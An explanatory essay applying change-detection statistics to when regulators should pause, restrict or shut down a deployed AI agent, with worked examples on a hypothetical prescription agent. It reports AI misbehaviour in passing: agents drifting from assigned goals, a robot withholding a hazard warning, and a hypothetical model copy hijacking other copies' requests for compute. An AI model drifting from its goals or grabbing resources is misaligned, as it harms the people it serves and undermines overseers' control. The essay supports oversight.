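# When an outside monitor should halt a deployed AI system after a change in behaviour that only the developer can see

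## The decision, the parties and what each of them sees

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the company behind it are using, such as a public chatbot or an agent that carries out tasks in other firms' software. The system may have an outside monitor, which could be a regulator, an auditor, or an embedded evaluator (an independent expert who works inside the company with something like an employee's access). If the monitor can stop the system, or have it stopped, it has to decide when to do so. The system may act acceptably for months and then begin to do harm, and the company can see this change in its own records while the monitor has to infer it.

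The outside party is the *monitor*. The company is the *developer*, and it earns money for as long as the system runs. A *behavioural shift* is a change in how the system acts, from acceptable to harmful, and the *change time* is the unknown moment when it happens. A *halt* is any order that stops the system; a pause is meant to be temporary and a shutdown permanent. The monitor's halt applies to one system, whereas *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the word for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The monitor's power to order a halt is partly an idealisation, since present law seldom grants it cleanly, as Perez found in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

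In a hypothetical case, a developer runs an agent that approves repeat prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies. The agent should refer requests that look unsafe to a human pharmacist. The monitor, a health regulator, sends the agent the same 200 fictitious unsafe requests every week and counts how many it approves. One day the agent starts to approve real requests of a kind it used to refer.

The regulator can halt the agent too early or too late. A *false halt* is a halt before any harmful shift has happened, and it makes patients wait for medicines that the agent would have renewed safely in seconds. *Detection delay* is the time between a harmful shift and the halt, and every day of it adds unsafe approvals. A regulator that halts on weaker evidence shortens the delay but causes more false halts.

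Statisticians have worked on this trade-off since the factory quality control of the 1920s and 1930s, as Halme and Koivunen recount in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). The usual aim is to detect the change with as little delay as possible while keeping the rate of false alarms low. Any halt before the change normally counts as a false alarm, whether it comes one day early or three years early, though Halme and Koivunen also describe a variant that penalises near misses less. How heavily to weigh each error is a question for the design of the stopping rule.

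### From observations to a probability

The monitor never observes the change time, but it can keep a running probability, called the *posterior*, that the change has already happened, given everything it has seen. Two quantities affect the posterior.

The *hazard rate* is the probability that the shift happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, uses the standard assumption that this rate is constant. If the regulator puts it at 1% a week, the chance of a shift within a year is then about 41%. The assumption is more convenient than realistic, because an AI system's hazard rate probably jumps on the day of an update. A monitor that knows the release calendar should use it when setting the rate.

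The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is after the shift than before it. A week is "bad" here if the agent approves three or more of the test requests. If 2% of weeks are bad before the shift and 20% after it, a bad week has a likelihood ratio of 10. Any other week has a ratio of 80/98, or about 0.82, which is weak evidence that the shift hasn't happened. The 20% figure is less certain than the 2%. Halme and Koivunen note that in practice the distribution after a change is usually not exactly known. This is arguably a bigger problem for an AI agent than for a worn machine part, because the agent can fail in ways nobody has listed.

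Each week the regulator updates its probability that the system has shifted. It first moves 1% of the probability on "no shift yet" to "shifted". It then converts the probability of a shift to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio of that week's result, and converts back to a probability. Over a long run of clean weeks, the probability of a shift settles near 4.5%, because the 1% hazard adds about as much each week as the clean result takes away. One bad week then raises it to about 37%. A second bad week straight afterwards raises it to about 86%, while a clean week would lower it only to 33%.

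A *stopping rule* specifies in advance, for every possible sequence of observations, whether to halt the system or let it run. One example is "halt once the posterior passes 50%". The regulator following this rule would let the system run after one bad week and halt it after two in a row. The rule can use only what the monitor has seen up to that day, so "they should have halted in March" is not a fair criticism if it relies on evidence that arrived later. A false halt doesn't necessarily mean the rule was wrong, because even a good rule can produce one.

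### Four things called a shift

These calculations all assume that the system was acceptable up to some moment. People use "shift" to describe at least four situations, and in one of them there was no such moment.

The first case is an altered model. The developer ships an update or gives the agent a new tool, such as permission to change doses as well as renew them. If harm follows, the change has a definite time, which the developer's release log will often record to the minute. A staged rollout makes that time a little less exact, since some pharmacies get the new version a week before the rest. Most updates presumably do no harm, so the date of an update doesn't prove a shift, but the monitor can use it to decide when to look harder.

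The rate of harm can also rise because the model's inputs change while the model stays the same. Forum users might share a phrasing that gets opioid requests approved, or the chain might open branches in a country whose drug names the agent handles badly. The agent would still treat any given request as it did before. The change time is then when the stream of requests changes, which may take weeks if the phrasing spreads slowly. In Halme and Koivunen's set-up, observations follow one probability distribution before the change time and another after it, whatever the cause. The cause matters a great deal to the regulator, because its 200 test requests never vary and so could reveal a change in the model but would miss a change in its inputs.

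Goal drift is harder to date, because an agent on a long task may move away from its assigned objective without anyone updating anything. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated stock-trading game. The agent was told to maximise profit, while messages during the game pushed it towards low-emission stocks. A drift score ran from 0 (all the money on the assigned goal) to 1. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted, while the newer models, all from 2025, stayed at about zero for 30 steps. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across settings. This is thin evidence about real deployments, because each experiment had only ten simulated runs and a second environment, an emergency-room queue, suggested that the effect depends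 heavily on the task.

Drift within a single run has only a loosely defined change time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as emerging "gradually from locally plausible actions", so no single step need look wrong, and the date of the shift depends on the observer's threshold. Menon and colleagues use different thresholds for different purposes. In one experiment they count a run as faithful to its instructions if the average score is below 0.2, and in another they count the agent as having switched goals if the score is above 0.8. If a run's score rose gradually from 0.2 to 0.8, an observer could place the change almost anywhere in between. Their score can also return to zero, whereas in the basic theory a change is permanent.

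Behaviour can also change within a single run when the deployed system has not changed. Suppose 3% of the prescription agent's long sessions drift, and 3% always have. The agent's behaviour changes during those sessions, but the drift is a fault the system has had since launch.

A fault that was present from the start but has only now been discovered will feel like a change to everyone involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. During limited internal use, a model for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The failures may have needed long tasks to appear, which makes them look like drift. But the tendency may also have been there all along, in which case only OpenAI's knowledge of it changed.

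A late discovery has no change time, so the monitor tests a fixed hypothesis, such as "this agent has always approved unsafe requests of this kind", and the hazard rate drops out of the calculation. Comparable logs from any time since launch are equally useful as evidence. Clean results also lower the monitor's suspicion further. If a regulator starts with a 20% suspicion of a built-in fault and uses the same weekly test as before, its suspicion is below 0.5% after twenty clean weeks and keeps falling. With a hazard of 1% a week, it would have levelled off near 4.5%.

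Confusing the two problems leads to serious errors. Suppose a regulator has seen a full clean year and then two bad weeks in a row. If it tests only for a fault present since launch, starting from that same 20%, it ends up with a probability under 0.1%, because the clean year outweighs the two bad weeks. If it allows for a shift, it ends up at 86%. Conversely, a monitor that mistakes an old fault for a recent shift will discount the early evidence, look for a harmful update that does not exist, and count the harm from last month instead of from launch.

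### What the developer has, understands and tells

In each of these situations the developer can see more than the monitor. It can keep the transcripts, run internal tests, inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and look up what it changed and when. The monitor sees public outputs and complaints, plus whatever is covered by its *monitoring access*, which defines what it may see and when. This access may cover logs, internal tests, weights and perhaps staff on site. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that providers typically keep their datasets, architectures, weights and training procedures private, often with trade-secret protection, while the regulator must prove non-compliance. Perez adds that the developer often learns of a model's capabilities first and most fully, and has legal, financial and reputational reasons to want the system to keep running.

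A developer that can see the shift may not know about it, because it may have the data without having understood it. Even if it has understood the data, it may not have told anyone.

Suppose the prescription agent's logs for 3 March contain forty unsafe approvals. The transcripts are stored with two million others, and the managers' dashboard shows only speed and customer satisfaction. The developer has the data, but nobody there has recognised that the approvals were unsafe.

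On 20 March an engineer runs a query for another purpose, sees the pattern and writes a memo. Her manager wants a second analysis before anyone outside the company is told. The pharmacy chain, which has a contract up for renewal, learns of the pattern on 10 April, and the regulator learns of it on 2 May. The developer therefore understands the pattern for three weeks before telling anyone outside, and for the next three weeks it has told only the pharmacy chain, which cannot order a halt.

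Both gaps appear in Perez's account. OpenAI took four days to trace an intrusion at the AI firm Hugging Face to its own agents, and Anthropic disclosed two delays in its own development only months afterwards. The gaps also matter legally. Under the EU's AI Act, as Perez describes it, a provider that is *aware* of a serious incident must report it within fifteen days at most. Such a duty covers what the engineer's memo reports but not what is recorded only in unread logs. A developer can therefore "know" about a change in at least two senses, by having it in its logs or by having someone who has noticed it. A monitor needs to know whether anyone was looking before it infers anything from the developer's silence.

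### The off-switch problem is a different one

A better-known family of models also addresses when to switch an AI system off, but there the AI is the informed party, and the worry is whether it will resist shutdown or invite it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) has the AI choose at each step between acting and asking, while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can correct or stop an action only if the AI has asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides: only the human knows what she values, and only the AI knows whether its proposed action is safe. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot has detected a failing shelf bracket that the operator cannot see. A safe retrieval adds 430 to her payoff and a hazardous one subtracts 840, so she would step in only if she put the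 chance of hazard above about 0.34, and she puts it at 0.30. Asking carries a penalty and would not change her decision, so the robot goes ahead with the hazardous grasp. If both sides had understood a request as a sign of danger, she would have stopped it at once. The robot and operator share a single payoff, and their obstacle is communication, whereas the developer and monitor have different payoffs because the developer earns from a system whose harms fall largely on others. The monitor can also halt the system without being asked. The robot's hidden condition is fixed from the outset, so the operator, like the monitor facing a late discovery, needs to test a hypothesis but does not need to find a change time.

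The monitor first needs a rule that would be right if the developer did nothing to influence the decision, including whether to pause, restrict or shut down the system. Applying any rule takes evidence, so the second question is how much of it outside tests can supply. But the developer's reports, silences and preference for delay all affect what that evidence is worth. How much they affect it depends on the monitor's access, which somebody has to design. The last question is who actually holds the power to halt a system and what they have done with it.

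## The stopping rule when the developer plays no part

Suppose for now that the developer neither helps nor hinders the monitor. The monitor runs its own checks, and the results depend only on how the system behaves. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*, and they know the best possible rule for a simple version of it. Few developers will be this passive, but the rule is still worth deriving because it gives the delay a monitor faces when the developer does not try to lengthen it.

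### The price of each error

The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the simple version in the early 1960s. He assumed that the hazard rate is constant, that the monitor knows how observations behave before and after the shift, and that the observations are independent of each other once the change time is fixed. A false halt costs a fixed amount, c1. Each period between the shift and the halt costs a further c2. The monitor wants the average of this total to be as small as possible:

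total cost = c1 (only if the halt is false) + c2 × (periods of detection delay)

Budkuley and Choudhari (2026), in *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, use the same two prices for a rating agency, which pays c1 for an unjustified downgrade and c2 for each period in which it misses a failed asset. (Their agency also faces a fund that shapes the data it sees, which is a harder problem.)

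Shiryaev's own formulation capped the probability of a false halt and minimised the average delay under that cap. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) that the two formulations lead to the same rule, because for a given cap there is a ratio of c1 to c2 that produces the same answer. A regulator can therefore start from whichever formulation is easier to defend. A cap probably sounds better in public, but it always implies some weight on a false halt relative to delay, even if nobody has calculated it.

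### Why the best rule is a threshold

To apply Shiryaev's rule, the monitor needs only one number from the past, the posterior. The monitor updates the posterior each period in the same two steps the pharmacy regulator used. If p is the current posterior and h the hazard rate, the monitor first replaces p with p + (1 − p)h, then multiplies the new odds, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio of the latest observation.

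The monitor can base its decision on the posterior p alone because, with a constant hazard and independent observations, two histories that lead to the same posterior also have the same prospects. At each posterior, it compares the expected loss from halting with the expected loss from continuing. Halting now has an expected loss of c1(1 − p), which falls linearly from c1 at p = 0 to zero at p = 1. Continuing has an expected loss of c2 × p for the coming period, plus the expected later loss if the monitor acts optimally from then on. At p = 0, continuing has the smaller expected loss, because the shift may occur next period and a halt would then no longer be false. At p = 1, halting is better because it has no expected loss, while continuing has an expected loss of at least c2.

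Between those two ends the costs cross only once, so the monitor never has to halt at 30%, go on at 40% and halt again at 50%. Veeravalli and Banerjee rule out further crossings by showing that the cost of going on is a concave function of p, which means its graph bends like an arch. It is concave because free information can't raise the expected cost. Suppose a monitor with a posterior of 40% learns whether the right figure is 20% or 60%. It could ignore this information and do no worse than before, so the average of the costs at 20% and 60% can't exceed the cost at 40%. An arch that starts below the straight line for the cost of halting and ends above it crosses that line once. The best rule is therefore to halt when the posterior first reaches a fixed threshold.

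A threshold also directly limits the rate of false halts. If the monitor halts at a posterior of 95%, that halt has a 5% chance of being false, so a 95% threshold keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. The true rate is usually somewhat lower because the posterior tends to jump past the threshold. To make the rate match a chosen cap exactly, the monitor usually has to find the threshold numerically, as Halme and Koivunen note.

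Small shifts are still hard to find. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's illustrations, the average of a noisy measurement moves by a tenth of the measurement's standard deviation. The change is invisible on a plot, and Shiryaev's rule with a threshold of 80% takes about 500 further observations to detect it.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the regulator of the prescription agent replaces its weekly batch of test requests with a short daily check. These figures are illustrative, and the hazard is deliberately high:

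- The hazard rate is 1% a day.
- A false halt costs 100 and a day of delay costs 10.
- The check raises a flag with probability 0.05 on a day before the shift and 0.20 on a day after it.

A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a clean day has a ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the posterior starts at zero, the hazard raises it to 1% and a flag raises it to about 3.9%. A second flag the next day raises it to about 17%, and a third to about 46%. Over a long run of clean days, the posterior settles near 5.4%.

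A simple comparison shows where the regulator should certainly not halt. Suppose it considers waiting exactly one more day and then halting whatever the check finds. If the shift has already happened, the extra day costs c2, so the expected cost of waiting is c2 × p. But the shift may also happen during that day, with probability (1 − p)h, and a halt that would have been false today is then correct tomorrow. That saves c1 × (1 − p)h on average. Waiting is cheaper whenever

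p/(1 − p) < c1 × h / c2

which here is 100 × 0.01 / 10 = 0.1, a posterior of 9.1%. Below that level the regulator should never halt, because waiting a day is a better option.

The true threshold is higher than this one-step bound because the regulator can let the system keep running if tomorrow's check is clean. That option makes waiting more valuable than the simple comparison assumes. Solving the example exactly gives a threshold at odds of about 0.20, or a posterior of 16.8%. Two flags in the first two days raise the posterior just above it.

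Given the losses assumed here for a false halt and for each day of undetected harm, the regulator should halt on very little evidence. After eight days without a flag, the posterior probability of a change has risen far enough from zero that a single flag justifies halting. About 78% of the regulator's halts will be false. The rule is still correct, because a false halt is no worse than ten days of undetected harm and the check is too weak to show within ten days whether the behaviour has changed. The average total loss is about 89, compared with 100 for switching the agent off on the first day, so the agent is barely worth running with a check this weak.

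### Doing without a hazard rate

A regulator may have no defensible figure for the hazard rate. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that does not need one. Factories were then using control charts, which compare each measurement with fixed limits and ignore earlier ones, so they can be slow to reveal a small change. Page's rule, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score instead. Each day the monitor adds the logarithm of that day's likelihood ratio to the score and resets the score to zero if it has fallen below zero. The monitor halts the system when the score reaches a set level. The score tends to fall back to zero before the shift and to climb after it. Because of the reset, a long clean record cannot offset new evidence of a shift, as it did for the regulator that tested only for a fault present since launch.

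Without a prior, the probability of a false halt has no definite value. The usual measure is the mean time to a false alarm, which is the average time the monitor would run before halting a system that never shifts. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed measuring the delay by its worst case over both the change time and the observations before it. He proved that CUSUM is close to the best rule under this criterion when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly the best.

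Lorden's criterion is pessimistic when the developer plays no part, because no one chooses when an ordinary fault occurs. Moustakides showed that the criterion corresponds to an opponent who can see the monitor's observations and times the change to cause the longest delay. Moshe Pollak's milder criterion corresponds to an opponent who knows how well the rule performs but can't see the observations. The choice between the two matters little when false alarms are rare. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), CUSUM and the closely related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure are then nearly optimal under both criteria. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure comes from letting the hazard rate in Shiryaev's rule shrink to zero.

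The theory also gives a short formula for the delay:

delay ≈ ln(mean time to a false alarm) / Kullback-Leibler divergence

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average log likelihood ratio of one observation after the shift. It measures how much evidence of the shift a typical day provides. In the example it is 0.20 × ln(4) + 0.80 × ln(0.84), or about 0.14. If the regulator will accept one false alarm a year, the delay is ln(365)/0.14, or about 42 days.

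This first-order figure is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and at one a year it greatly overstates the detection delay. A flag adds about eight times as much to the score as a clean day subtracts, so the regulator can use a whole-number version of CUSUM. Each flag adds 8 and each clean day subtracts 1, but the score never falls below zero. If the regulator halts the system when the score reaches 18, an exact calculation gives one false alarm every 367 days and an average of about 20 daily checks to detect a shift that begins with the score at zero. Three flags with no more than six clean days between them are enough for a halt.

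In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of Shiryaev's rule, a more refined formula also overestimated the delay. With a false-alarm probability of about 12%, the predicted delay was 10.3 periods and the simulated delay was 6.9. With a probability of about six in a million, the predicted delay was 30.2 periods and the simulated delay was 27.6.

In the formula, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/0.14, or about 16 days. The evidence gathered per day matters far more, since doubling it halves the delay. A regulator with a weak check and little tolerance for delay will therefore gain more from improving the check than from accepting more false alarms.

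A cap on false alarms can also hide an assumption about how harmful a false halt is. In the example, twenty days of delay cause a loss of about 200, twice the loss from a false halt. A regulator that allows no more than one false alarm a year is acting as if a false halt caused a loss much greater than 100.

### A test on hallucinations

Few people have tried to apply this theory to the outputs of AI systems. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that anyone running a language model should use change-point alarms to watch for shifts in measures such as error rates and refusals, but reports no experiment. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports an experiment on a much smaller scale, which looked for the moment within a single answer when a language model starts to make things up.

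The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators had marked every invented passage. The test set held 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained at least one such passage. Time is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one by one. The hazard rate was about 0.0044 per token, and invented passages lasted about 11 tokens on average. At every token, Itkin's detectors received 33 measurements, including statistics of the text and the probabilities that the model had given to its own words.

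He estimated the Kullback-Leibler divergence at about 3.5 per token. If the detector may raise one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. His fastest detector, a neural network whose output he fed into a CUSUM score, took 11.5 tokens. A simple linear classifier took 31, and a CUSUM that modelled the measurements with the wrong probability distributions took about 41.

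Those delays count only the cases that a detector caught, and the fastest detector caught only 24% of all cases. A classifier with no memory of earlier tokens was slower, at 17.9 tokens, but caught 40%. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay for his main detectors rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The allowance for false alarms was already generous, at one per 100 tokens. The answers averaged about 126 tokens, so this allows roughly one false alarm for every answer that contains no invention.

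Itkin traces most of the gap to the score. He proves that the delay of any CUSUM depends on how much evidence its score captures, which cannot exceed the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The best network captured about 0.78 per token out of an estimated 3.5, which alone would lengthen the delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. He attributes the remaining factor of two to short answers and strong correlation between successive scores. Rescaling the network's confidence changes nothing, because the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Adding a measurement of whether repeated answers contradict each other didn't help either, even though it carried new information.

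The figure of 1.3 tokens shouldn't be taken as a hard minimum, because it comes from the same first-order formula that gave 42 days instead of 20, and Itkin treats it as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The low catch rate probably doesn't carry over to a deployed system, because the study covers one collection of texts and its invented passages ended by themselves after a few words, whereas a regulator may have weeks to gather evidence about a lasting shift. But a regulator's daily flag would probably still lose some of the evidence in the data, as the study's score did, because it also compresses many transcripts into one number.

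### When the premises are wrong

Shiryaev's result assumes a known hazard rate, and an error in that rate changes how the regulator interprets every flag. Suppose the true hazard in the example is 0.1% a day but the regulator uses 1%. After a long clean run, its posterior is 5.4% when it should be about 0.5%. One flag then raises it to 21% instead of 2.5%, so the regulator would halt a system it had little reason to suspect.

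A hazard rate that changes over time causes a stranger problem. Suppose the developer will install an update tonight that has a 50% chance of causing a harmful shift. The one-step bound becomes odds of 100 × 0.5 / 10 = 5, so the regulator should not halt today even with a posterior of 80%. If it waits until tomorrow, there is a good chance that its halt will no longer count as false. No sensible regulator would wait for patients to come to harm to make its order look justified, so the example must penalise false halts in the wrong way.

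Cooper and Meyn (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, make this objection with the example of a car engine. A driver hears a noise, then feels a loss of power, and an hour later the engine fails. The driver would welcome an alarm shortly before the failure, but under a flat penalty it counts as a complete error. Cooper and Meyn instead apply a penalty for each period by which the halt comes too early. With a constant hazard of 1% a day the two methods agree, because a shift that hasn't happened yet is always 100 days away on average, so a penalty of 1 for each lost day has the same expected value as a flat penalty of 100.

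Counting harm by the day also makes the one-step bound easier to understand. The odds of 0.1 are the value of one day of good service (1) divided by the harm of one bad day (10). The bound then stays at 0.1 whatever the hazard rate, and the odd advice about tonight's update disappears.

The engine also gives warning signs before it fails, which the basic theory rules out. Cooper and Meyn write that when observations before the shift carry information about its timing, computing the best rule is intractable outside special cases such as Shiryaev's, so they settle for finding the best rule of the CUSUM type. They also recall a known result that when a well-designed CUSUM with a high threshold raises a false alarm, the observations leading up to it look much like those from a real shift. Someone who later reviews a halt using only the monitor's records will therefore often be unable to tell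 that it was a false alarm.

The regulator must also know how the system behaves after the shift. Suppose the shift raises the daily flag rate to 10%, when the regulator designed its score for 20%. With the same rule (add 8, subtract 1, halt at 18), the regulator takes about 70 checks on average to halt, instead of 20. The score tends to fall even after the shift, because 0.10 × 8 is less than 0.90 × 1, so the regulator halts only when several flags occur close together. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would then lengthen the delay very quickly, rather than logarithmically as in the formula. If the shift leaves the flag rate at 5%, the first halt comes after 367 days on average, the same as with no shift.

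Statisticians have several methods for handling a shift of unknown size. The monitor can re-estimate the behaviour after the shift each day from the data, or it can average over a range of possible behaviours. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that both methods achieve the same first-order delay as if the monitor had known the behaviour after the shift in advance, but they require storing past observations instead of a single score. A third method is to design the rule for the hardest case in a chosen set. All three need a set of candidate behaviours to begin with, and none of them helps if the monitor never checks the kind of request that has gone wrong.

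The simple threshold may also be inadequate. Ludkovski, in *Monte Carlo Methods for Adaptive Disorder Problems*, studies a monitor that does not know the size of the change, cannot rely on a constant hazard rate, and is penalised for misjudging the size. This monitor has to track a distribution over when the change happened and how large it was, not just a single posterior probability, and Ludkovski finds it difficult to justify any particular threshold. He instead simulates many possible futures and compares the losses from halting with the losses from continuing. A regulator could do this, but it would be much harder to write into a public rule.

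The assumption that observations are independent is probably the least realistic one for a language model. Users adapt their requests to earlier answers, tools feed results into later prompts, and one bad source document can affect a week of outputs. Xie therefore recommends treating the whole history of interactions as one dependent process and checking whether today's score is unusual given that history.

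A regulator that ignores this dependence counts the same evidence twice. Suppose flags tend to cluster, so that the probability of a flag on the day after a flagged day is 0.30 before the shift and 0.40 after it. A second flag in a row then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, and two flags at launch raise the posterior to about 6% instead of 17%. A regulator that multiplied the odds by 4 for each flag would halt by mistake. The theory extends to dependent observations if the monitor uses likelihood ratios that take past observations into account, but the resulting formulas can be very inaccurate for short delays. In Itkin's data, the standard correction for correlation predicted a delay of about 126 tokens, but the detector took 11.5.

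The last premise is that each day of delay does the same amount of harm. Harm may grow as more pharmacies adopt the agent, in which case the regulator should halt earlier than under the simple rule. It may also occur mostly on the first day, as with a leak of patient records, in which case a quick halt prevents much less harm than c2 implies.

A small chance of catastrophe matters more than either. Suppose that each day after the shift carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster whose harm is 100,000, a thousand times that of a false halt. This adds 10 to each day's expected harm, doubling c2 to 20. The threshold falls from 16.8% to 4.8%, below the 5.4% at which the posterior settles when every check is clean. The regulator would halt the agent on the fourteenth day even if it had never seen a flag, because the hazard raises the posterior faster than clean results from such a weak check can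 lower it.

The threshold for halting is very sensitive to the daily chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If that chance is 1 in a million, the threshold hardly changes. If it is 1 in 1,000, the regulator should halt by the second day whatever the check finds. The regulator can't distinguish between these cases from a few weeks of logs, so it has to choose a figure by judgment. Leaving the disaster out of the calculation amounts to choosing zero. The regulator can avoid an immediate shutdown by finding a stronger check, showing that the hazard rate is much lower than 1% a day, or restricting the agent so that the disaster is no longer possible.

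## Pausing, restricting or shutting down

The threshold of 16.8% came from setting the loss from a false halt at 100, the value of all the good service the prescription agent would still have provided. That figure suits a permanent shutdown. The regulator could instead pause the agent for three days, or let it run but stop it from approving opioids. These orders lose less good service if the agent turns out to be sound, but some prevent only part of the harm if it doesn't, so each order needs its own threshold.

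### The available actions

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early list of the options. They wrote for developers who need to rein in their own models, but a monitor with enough power could order the same steps. Their list runs from limits on users, volume, features and uses to shutdown, which ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying it. On the prescription agent, the steps might look like this:

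| Action | Example | Service lost | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Only hospital pharmacies keep access | All other branches go back to manual approval | Unsafe approvals in the hospitals |
| Limit volume | Each branch may send 100 requests a day | Patients wait once a branch reaches its cap | Every request under the cap is as risky as before |
| Limit features | A filter sends all opioid approvals to a pharmacist | Opioid renewals take longer | Unsafe approvals of other drugs |
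| Limit tools | The agent recommends and a pharmacist approves | Most of the time saved | Pharmacists may approve without reading |
| Full pause | The agent is off for three days | Three days of service, plus the switch to manual approval and back | None from the agent until it resumes |
| Removal | The agent never returns | All future service | Only the errors of whatever replaces it |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for shutdown. In the running example, a day of good service is worth 1 and a day of harm is worth −10. If a restriction removes a share *s* of the service and a share *r* of the harm, and the regulator can lift it the next day without loss, then imposing it for a day is worthwhile when the posterior odds of harm exceed *s*/(10*r*). A response is therefore gentle enough for a low threshold only if *s* is small relative to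 *r*.

Sending opioid approvals to a pharmacist might remove 10% of the service and 80% of the harm. The threshold for doing so is then odds of 0.0125, a posterior of about 1.2%. The agent passes that level on its second day even if every check is clean, so the restriction should be a standing condition of use almost from the start. A cap that halves the volume removes half the service and half the harm, so its threshold is odds of 0.1, a posterior of 9.1%, the same as for stopping the agent completely for the day. Although a cap is gentler than a full stop, it doesn't justify earlier action unless the harm depends on speed, as it may when a model mass-produces misinformation.

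A targeted restriction also requires the monitor to know where the harm comes from. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a language model starts giving answers unrelated to its users' requests. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users, but about 15% of that group's requests still get unrelated answers. The staff can't identify the cause in time and shut the model down. They later find that one copy of the model had been hijacking requests to other copies to gain computing power, a problem that no limit on users could have fixed.

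Removing a system tends to do more harm as people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. Removing an established model can break its customers' software, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths. They advise developers to arrange fallbacks in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. Fallbacks also help the monitor, because they reduce the harm done by a false shutdown. If a fallback preserved half the value of the prescription service, the loss from a false shutdown would be 50 instead of 100, and the one-step bound would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%.

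All of these measures depend on someone controlling access to the model. Once a developer has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, an order to the developer no longer affects every copy.

### A pause as a purchase of information

A pause stops the harm for a few days, but its main value may be that it lets the regulator test the agent more thoroughly than a short daily check allows. Suppose a three-day pause reveals for certain whether the agent has shifted. If it hasn't, the total loss from the pause is 15, made up of 3 for the interrupted service and 12 for moving every branch to manual approval and back. Replacing 100 with 15 lowers the one-step bound from 9.1% to about 1.5%.

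The 1.5% threshold is only a first approximation, because the agent resumes after a false pause and can still shift the next day, so the regulator may have to pause it again. A regulator using this threshold would never let the agent run for more than two days at a time, since the posterior reaches 1.55% after two clean checks. It would order about fifty false pauses before the shift, for a total loss of about 760, compared with 100 for removing the agent on the first day.

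*A Quickest Detection Problem with False Negatives* (De Angelis, Garg and Zhou, 2022) solves a problem with this structure. An observer continuously watches a noisy signal, without penalty, and can test at any moment whether the change has happened. Each test carries a fixed penalty. Tests give no false positives, but they have a known probability of missing a change that has happened. The observer keeps watching and testing until a test finds the change, and aims to minimise the total penalty from tests and delay.

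The best strategy is again a fixed threshold, which the observer uses over and over. The observer tests whenever the posterior reaches the threshold. After a clean test the posterior drops, and the observer waits for it to climb back before testing again. If the posterior was p and the test misses a fraction m of real changes, the posterior after a clean test is

m × p / (1 − (1 − m) × p)

In one simulation, the test misses 40% of changes, and the observer tests whenever the probability that the system has changed reaches a threshold of 79.2%. A clean test lowers that probability only to 60.3%. The observer runs seven tests: five before the change, one that misses it and one that finds it. The average is about 2.1, which is 1 divided by the product of the threshold and the detection rate, but in this run the change came unusually late.

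De Angelis and colleagues show that, for a test that never misses, the problem reduces to Shiryaev's, except that the cost of a false alarm becomes the whole expected cost of starting again. A fresh start costs about 89 on average and removal costs 100, so a sound agent is worth only about 11 to the regulator. A false pause followed by a restart would cost 15 + 89 = 104, slightly more than a false shutdown. The regulator therefore shouldn't use the three-day pause at any posterior, even though it gives a perfect answer.

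If the branches could switch over more easily, so that a false pause caused a loss of 5 in total, the regulator should pause when the posterior reaches about 8.8%. The average total loss would then fall from 89 to about 64. The one-step bound for this pause is only 0.5%, so a regulator who used it would still pause far too early. A daily check that flagged half of all days after the shift, instead of a fifth, would also help. A sound agent would then be worth well over 15, and the original three-day pause would be justified.

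Less reliable tests raise the threshold because each one provides less information. They also shorten the wait between tests, increase the number of tests and delay the final detection. As the test becomes almost useless, the threshold approaches certainty. De Angelis and colleagues accept that this is undesirable in practice, because a high enough posterior should lead to some action however poor the test is. They outline but don't solve a version in which the observer may declare the change without testing, much as a regulator might remove the agent without pausing it first. They also leave open the case of tests that raise false alarms, which would keep a sound agent switched off.

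Their model assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the change. For an AI system this is probably too optimistic. If the agent has started to approve a kind of request that the regulator's test doesn't contain, running the same test again will miss the change again. A second clean result would then provide almost no new evidence, but the formula would lower the posterior probability of a change as much as if the test were new.

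### What should end a pause

During a pause, the agent produces no outputs for the regulator to sample and no new complaints, so the regulator's posterior stays where it was. If it was high enough to justify the pause, it is still high enough to continue it, and nothing the regulator sees from outside will ever justify a restart. Customers may meanwhile move to a competitor, as O'Brien and colleagues warn of long outages, which may leave little service to restore. Without a restart rule, a pause can therefore become a shutdown that nobody decided on.

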